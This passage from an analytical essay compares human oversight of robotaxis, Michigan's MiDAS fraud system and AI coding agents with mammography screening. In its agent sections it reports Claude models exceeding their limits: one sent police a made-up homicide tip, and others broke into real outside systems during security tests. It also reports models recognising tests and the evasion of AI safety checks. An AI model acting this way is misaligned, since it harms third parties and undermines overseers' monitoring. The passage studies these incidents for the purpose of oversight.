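Across all crash types, there were 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, or about three of the latter where human drivers would have had 58. An earlier paper by Waymo's researchers, which Waymo says the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted, covered 56.7 million miles and also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

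These percentages depend on how Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers. It starts with police records for ordinary streets in the same cities, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human drivers' injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report. Without that adjustment, the 82% would be about 74%, which is still a large difference.

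The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

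*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little, since Collision Repair Mag reports that it covers only about 555,000 miles, in which a human would have had about two crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo's own page gives a much larger reduction, 90% for injury crashes. The two figures measure different crashes in different years, but the benchmark probably explains some of the gap too. Teoh and colleagues used human crashes from the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets it serves, which may well be more dangerous. For injury crashes across all cities, the IIHS found an 81% reduction, nearly the same as Waymo's 82%.

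Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human drivers and 90% lower than those for people driving the newest cars with modern driver assistance, so better cars explain very little of the gap.

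Empty cars may explain more of the difference in injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it, which leaves fewer people to injure. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted. But Waymo's figures also show 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, a measure that depends much less on how many people are on board. Most of Waymo's advantage therefore seems to come from having fewer and milder crashes.

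None of these studies compares a driverless Waymo with a Waymo that has a safety driver. Teoh and colleagues counted 25 police-reportable crashes with a safety driver present, but Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. A city deciding whether robotaxis are safer than ordinary taxis has little need for this comparison, but a screening programme does need to compare the proposed system with the two readers it already has.

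### Cruise left the dragging out of its report

On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*. She survived with life-threatening injuries and later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with General Motors.

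Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, and nobody could have predicted this failure from crash rates. A human driver would almost certainly have stayed still or got out to look. This is a good example of how a human check can help even when the machine performs better on average.

Cruise's response to the crash arguably did the company more harm than the crash itself. American rules require operators to report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and according to NHTSA, two of Cruise's reports did not mention the dragging. Cruise staff later provided a video that showed it. California regulators said the cars were a danger to the public, and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Cruise also paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, and the U.S. Attorney's Office,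 Northern District of California, announced that the company had admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation.

Fortune (2024) reports that a law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination". Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Teoh and colleagues name the Cruise crash as one of two that were enough to shut down a driverless programme.

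Crash comparisons for driverless cars still rely on reports that the companies write themselves. Jang had an AI model classify crashes from the operators' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised only seven of them from the text. The descriptions didn't mention the airbag in at least 20 of the 112 crashes where one had gone off. A screening programme should therefore not let the AI's vendor investigate or describe the cancers its software missed. The health service already holds the images and the diagnoses, so it can do both itself.

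Cruise also published no comparable mileage, so nobody outside the company could tell whether its 50 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data meant its cars crashed more often than Waymo's.

### Tesla's million miles

Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. On 20 August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. Tesla announced on 3 September that its robotaxis had passed one million unsupervised miles in total, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

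The main safety claim also comes from Tesla itself. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) quotes it from an earnings call. Even if "notable" covers every crash that a person would report to the police, zero crashes in 380,000 miles is compatible with a true rate of almost eight per million miles, about twice the human rate in the IIHS study. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a one in five chance of recording no crashes over the same distance.

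A million miles without such a crash would be more informative because it would put the upper limit on the rate at three per million miles, a little below the human rate. That is still too few miles to learn anything useful about deaths, which happen about once in 92 million miles. Tesla has removed its monitors with much less public evidence than Waymo has now, though Waymo had little more than Tesla when it reached its first million miles.

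### Michigan's fraud machine

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits while earning wages. MiDAS could make a fraud finding and set the penalty by itself. It reviewed new cases and old ones, some from as far back as 2007, according to GovTech.

One of its methods was to average wages over a quarter. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other nine. Her employer reported $5,200 for the quarter, which averages to $400 a week over 13 weeks. She therefore appeared to have worked in every week that she claimed benefits, and to have lied when she truthfully reported earning nothing.

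Small differences in record-keeping could have the same effect. Northern Express (2025) describes a part-time worker who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported her actual earnings for each week. The figures didn't match, MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud, and it took her a year and a half to clear her name.

The agency stopped these automatic decisions in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a first review of some of the cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the full results and covers everyone who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

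| Who made the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

This doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate, because nobody assigned the cases at random and the computer may have referred a different kind of case to them. The 44% is itself alarming, because it means that people had already handled about 10,000 of the accusations that were later reversed.

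An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons. Among the reversed cases that involved staff, 72% had relied on averaged wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The investigators had followed the same bad rule as the computer, so their mistakes were almost perfectly correlated with the computer's.

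A reversal also didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Other cases were reversed because employers couldn't supply weekly wage figures. The review shows that the agency lacked grounds for most of its fraud findings, but it doesn't show that 85% of the claims were correct.

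### What twenty cases would have shown

An audit of cleared mammograms needs thousands of exams because missed cancers are rare. Michigan could have learned what it needed from 20 cases. At an 85% reversal rate, about 17 of them would have been wrong. If the agency had accepted a 5% error rate, even four wrong cases would have been a clear warning, because a system with that error rate would produce four or more less than 2% of the time.

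The agency could also easily have run a silent deployment, letting MiDAS make findings for a month without sending any letters and then having staff investigate a random sample from scratch. Before that, it could have tested the system on its years of old cases.

But the auditors would have had to ask the employer for weekly wages and the claimant for an explanation. Staff who only checked whether MiDAS had applied the averaging rule correctly would have approved many of the bad findings, as the investigators did. In mammography, the equivalent of these inquiries is following women up to see whether cancer appears.

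### How both cases compare with screening

Robotaxi crashes are detected much sooner than missed cancers. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026 and had about ten injury crashes a month. If a software update doubled the number of crashes, the company should notice within a month or so, whereas an English screening programme could wait three years for its interval cancers to appear. This makes it more reasonable for Waymo to gather evidence as it expands, though deaths remain too rare to monitor this way. A few phone calls could have shown within days whether Michigan's automated benefit decisions were right, but the state took almost four years to finish checking them.

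In all three fields, the organisation that saves money on staff does not suffer most from a mistake. Robotaxi companies at least face large claims when they injure someone. The Michigan agency made money from its mistakes, by charging penalties and seizing wages and tax refunds, until it had to refund more than $20.8 million. A missed cancer costs a screening programme little at first, and a refund cannot undo a late diagnosis. The case for requiring strong evidence in advance is therefore better in screening than in the other two fields.

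In Michigan, the chance to object protected people less than it should have. Only about 7% of the fraud cases were settled on appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations, so they couldn't appeal in time. An injured pedestrian knows that something went wrong, but may need the company's video to prove what. A woman whose cancer the AI missed gets a letter saying her mammogram was normal, so she has no reason to object. A low number of complaints is therefore no evidence that AI-cleared exams are safe.

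The human check is easiest to restore for robotaxis, because a company can park its cars while passengers travel some other way. Benefit agencies and screening programmes have to keep making decisions. Michigan gave fraud decisions back to trained staff in 2015, but claims surged during the pandemic. By December 2022, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not paid the claims in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Honest claimants were waiting for money because there weren't enough staff to review their cases. A screening programme that had let its readers go would face the same shortage, and women would have to wait for their results.

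## AI agents that write code and act online

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and filling in web forms. Programmers use agents to write software, usually with two human checks. The agent asks its user for permission before a risky step, and another programmer reads the finished change before it is added to the main code, a check called code review. Companies are now reducing both checks because agents produce more than people have time to read.

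### Three times as many changes to review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

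| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted across the company (earlier level = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company used to handle, it now handles 310. The number with no human review has risen from about 11 to about 99, so the amount of code that no second person reads has grown roughly ninefold. Human reviewers commented on more changes than before (about 65, up from 39), but the share they commented on fell from 39% to about 21%.

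The company had no trial showing that it could do without these reviews. It ran short of reviewers, and late in the study it began letting software approve some changes.

Reviewers elsewhere are also writing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes made with AI and by 54% on other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes made with AI.

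In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. This creates a risk of automation bias, and an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, much as Michigan's fraud investigators followed the same bad rule as the computer.

### Reverts and interval cancers

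He and colleagues found that reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes after the company adopted AI. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that counting reverts misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

Reverts are a much weaker measure of harm than interval cancers. Most interval cancers cause symptoms, so they are found however carelessly somebody read the mammogram. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it instead of patching it. When people read less code they may notice fewer faults, so the revert rate could fall because the check had got worse. In that respect the revert rate is more like the number of cancers found at screening, which also falls when readers miss more.

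The number of faults can also grow while the share of changes reverted stays the same. If the company makes three times as many changes and reverts the same share, customers meet about three times as many faults of that kind. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than all changes per developer, by an estimated 2.6 times against 1.8 times. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

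To get something closer to an interval cancer count, a company could record every outage, security hole and customer complaint, trace each to the change that caused it, and note whether a person had read that change. It could also choose at random which low-risk changes skip human review. Without random selection, differences between reviewed and unreviewed code may only reflect which changes people thought worth reading.

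### What users approve

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on its model Claude. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In August 2026, the agent stopped asking by default on several paid plans. A separate AI check now judges the riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user wanted.

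People can approve 97% of requests and still be paying attention, because most requests are harmless. Screening in England similarly clears more than 96% of women. The important number is how many dangerous requests people refuse. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. The AI check judged the same commands.

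| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the AI check caught 89%. The comparison is paired, like ScreenTrustCAD's, so it shows how much each would add to the other. The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so keeping them as a backup would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the Dutch screening data, by contrast, the second reader caught about a third of the cancers that the first had missed.

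The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and real users may take more care. Real users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read when the question seems worth their time. But even if they caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would catch less than half as many as the AI check did.

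Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI check. Users weren't randomly assigned to either mode. If the systems also flagged sessions because the check had blocked something, the second group would contain more harmless sessions, which would lower its percentage.

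How much harm the human check was preventing in ordinary use depends on how often agents try something dangerous. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne reports that Anthropic's monitoring of one model found attempts to get round a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. If the same limit applied to permission requests, 100,000 of them would include at most ten dangerous ones. The table combines this limit with the testers' results and the AI check's 0.4% false-alarm rate from an earlier Anthropic test.

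| Per 100,000 requests | Human approval | AI check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 3,000 | About 410 |
| Dangerous requests stopped, out of ten | About 1 | About 9 |

These figures are rough and come from different models and different people, but they suggest that the human check stopped very few dangerous actions, and that users made nearly all of the 3,000 refusals for other reasons, such as wanting the job done differently. Those corrections also have some value, and users can't make them if they no longer see the requests.

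Users had already switched off all permission requests at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions, and for those users the AI check is an extra safeguard.

### A miss rate of 7%, or 81%

The AI check's error rate varies widely with the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions at the company. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the check with artificial cases, and after improvements it missed 7% of them. An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used requests where the user's aim was clear but the permitted target or extent was not. It found the highest miss rate, which Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports as 81% across 128 scenarios.

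| Test cases | Missed by the AI check |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that staff had refused or that were flagged later | 17% |
| 1,053 plainly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

None of these figures is the miss rate in ordinary use. The estimate from the 52 real actions comes closest, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also has verification bias, because it includes only the dangerous actions that somebody noticed.

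In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. One user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user is the best judge of what they meant, so a person's advantage should be greatest on ambiguous requests. The experiment couldn't show this because its commands were plainly dangerous.

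Part of the 81% arose because the check doesn't examine edits to files inside the user's project. Anthropic lets these edits through because people can review them later in the version control history. But at the company He and colleagues studied, almost a third of changes received no human review. A company could easily drop the approval step, assuming that code review will catch mistakes, and then cut code review because the agent has a safety check. Anthropic also reports that business users of the AI check submit about 25% more changes, which gives reviewers more work.

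### A false tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

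Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they hadn't known about the tip and, when they checked, found that the website had marked it as spam and never passed it on. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and other cases, some involving government websites, had minimal real-world impact.

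The impact was small largely because a spam filter worked. The delay in discovering the incident matters more, as evidence about monitoring. For 72 days, anyone using Anthropic's known incidents to judge whether the model could safely use live websites would have counted this test as incident-free. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 such tasks a day and submits one harmful form in every 10,000. If the company took 72 days to discover the first harmful form, the agent would submit about seven in that time.

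The delay is longer in breast screening, but in England its length is known, as is the rough number of interval cancers to expect. The false tip might never have surfaced, because the police had no reason to look in their spam records.

Complete logs help only if somebody searches them for the right thing. Earlier in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 session records found three such incidents but overlooked a set of relevant records. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August, partly because staff were gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

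### Which lessons from screening still hold

Paired comparison works well for testing a check on an agent's actions, because a person and the software can both judge the same request before anything happens. It works less well for testing the agent itself, because once somebody refuses a request, the agent takes another route and nobody can observe what the original route would have led to. Paired screening trials have the same problem with interval cancers.

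Developers who update a check should report how many attacks it newly catches and how many it newly misses, as well as the net change. Apollo retested the improved check on new attacks. The new version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic published both figures, and vendors of mammography software should do the same when they release a new version.

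Audits need a different design here because dangerous actions are rare. If ten of every 100,000 actions are dangerous and the check blocks nine of them, a random audit of 100,000 allowed actions would find about one. By comparison, the mammograms that the AI cleared in AITIC contained about 55 cancers per 100,000. A company can instead plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many get through. Planted cases reveal only the kinds of failure somebody has thought of, so people should also read some of the actions the check almost blocked.

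A plan for restoring the human reader is just as necessary here as in screening, and its first step is easier. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor, built for the company's own tests, that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Finding people to do the work is harder. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company would have to comment on nearly twice as many changes as they do now to get back to 39%.

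Other lessons depend on conditions that agents often don't meet. A mammography programme checks the same kind of image for cancer every day, but an agent's work changes with each new model and when the human check is removed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Results from short, supervised sessions may not apply to an agent that runs unattended for hours.

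The possible harm also has no clear upper limit. A missed cancer can kill, but it harms one patient, whereas one command can wipe out a database that thousands of people depend on. Within Anthropic, the AI check stopped Claude from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A screening programme can set a limit of 38 conspicuous misses a year because the harm from each miss is roughly predictable. For agents, limiting the number of errors isn't enough, and some actions should need a person's approval however well the software performs. Claude Code's AI check, for example, is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination.

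Agents may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas mammography software can't detect whether an image comes from a trial or a clinic. When Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, in extreme scenarios, it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The company therefore didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in reality, according to a passage from its report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

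A model can also mistake a real system for a test. In the break-ins, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted signs that the systems were real. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the systems were real. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for mammography software, and a company has to keep monitoring the agent's real work after testing ends.

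### Where software checks are easier to retire

There is a good argument for removing some of these human checks sooner than a radiologist's review of scans. Programmers can run thousands of automated tests on a change within minutes, release it to a few users first, and restore the old version if it fails. Logs record each step the agent took. Wrongly approving a change may waste an hour's work, whereas a missed cancer can grow for years. False alarms also do less harm than recalling a patient unnecessarily, because an agent whose harmless action is blocked usually tries another way.

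For routine edits to a well-tested project with no access to live systems or private data, the human approval step seems to catch little. A company could reasonably drop it after a few weeks of paired comparison, and requiring evidence on the scale of EDITH would be excessive.

The argument fails when the safeguards aren't independent or the action can't be undone. If the same agent writes the code and its tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. If an agent leaks data, nobody can undo the leak. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

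A harmful action that can be reversed still does harm until somebody notices it. The police could have deleted the false tip in seconds, but they didn't know it was there for more than 11 weeks. Before a company removes a human check on the grounds that mistakes are easy to undo, it should plant some harmless mistakes and measure how long its staff take to find them.
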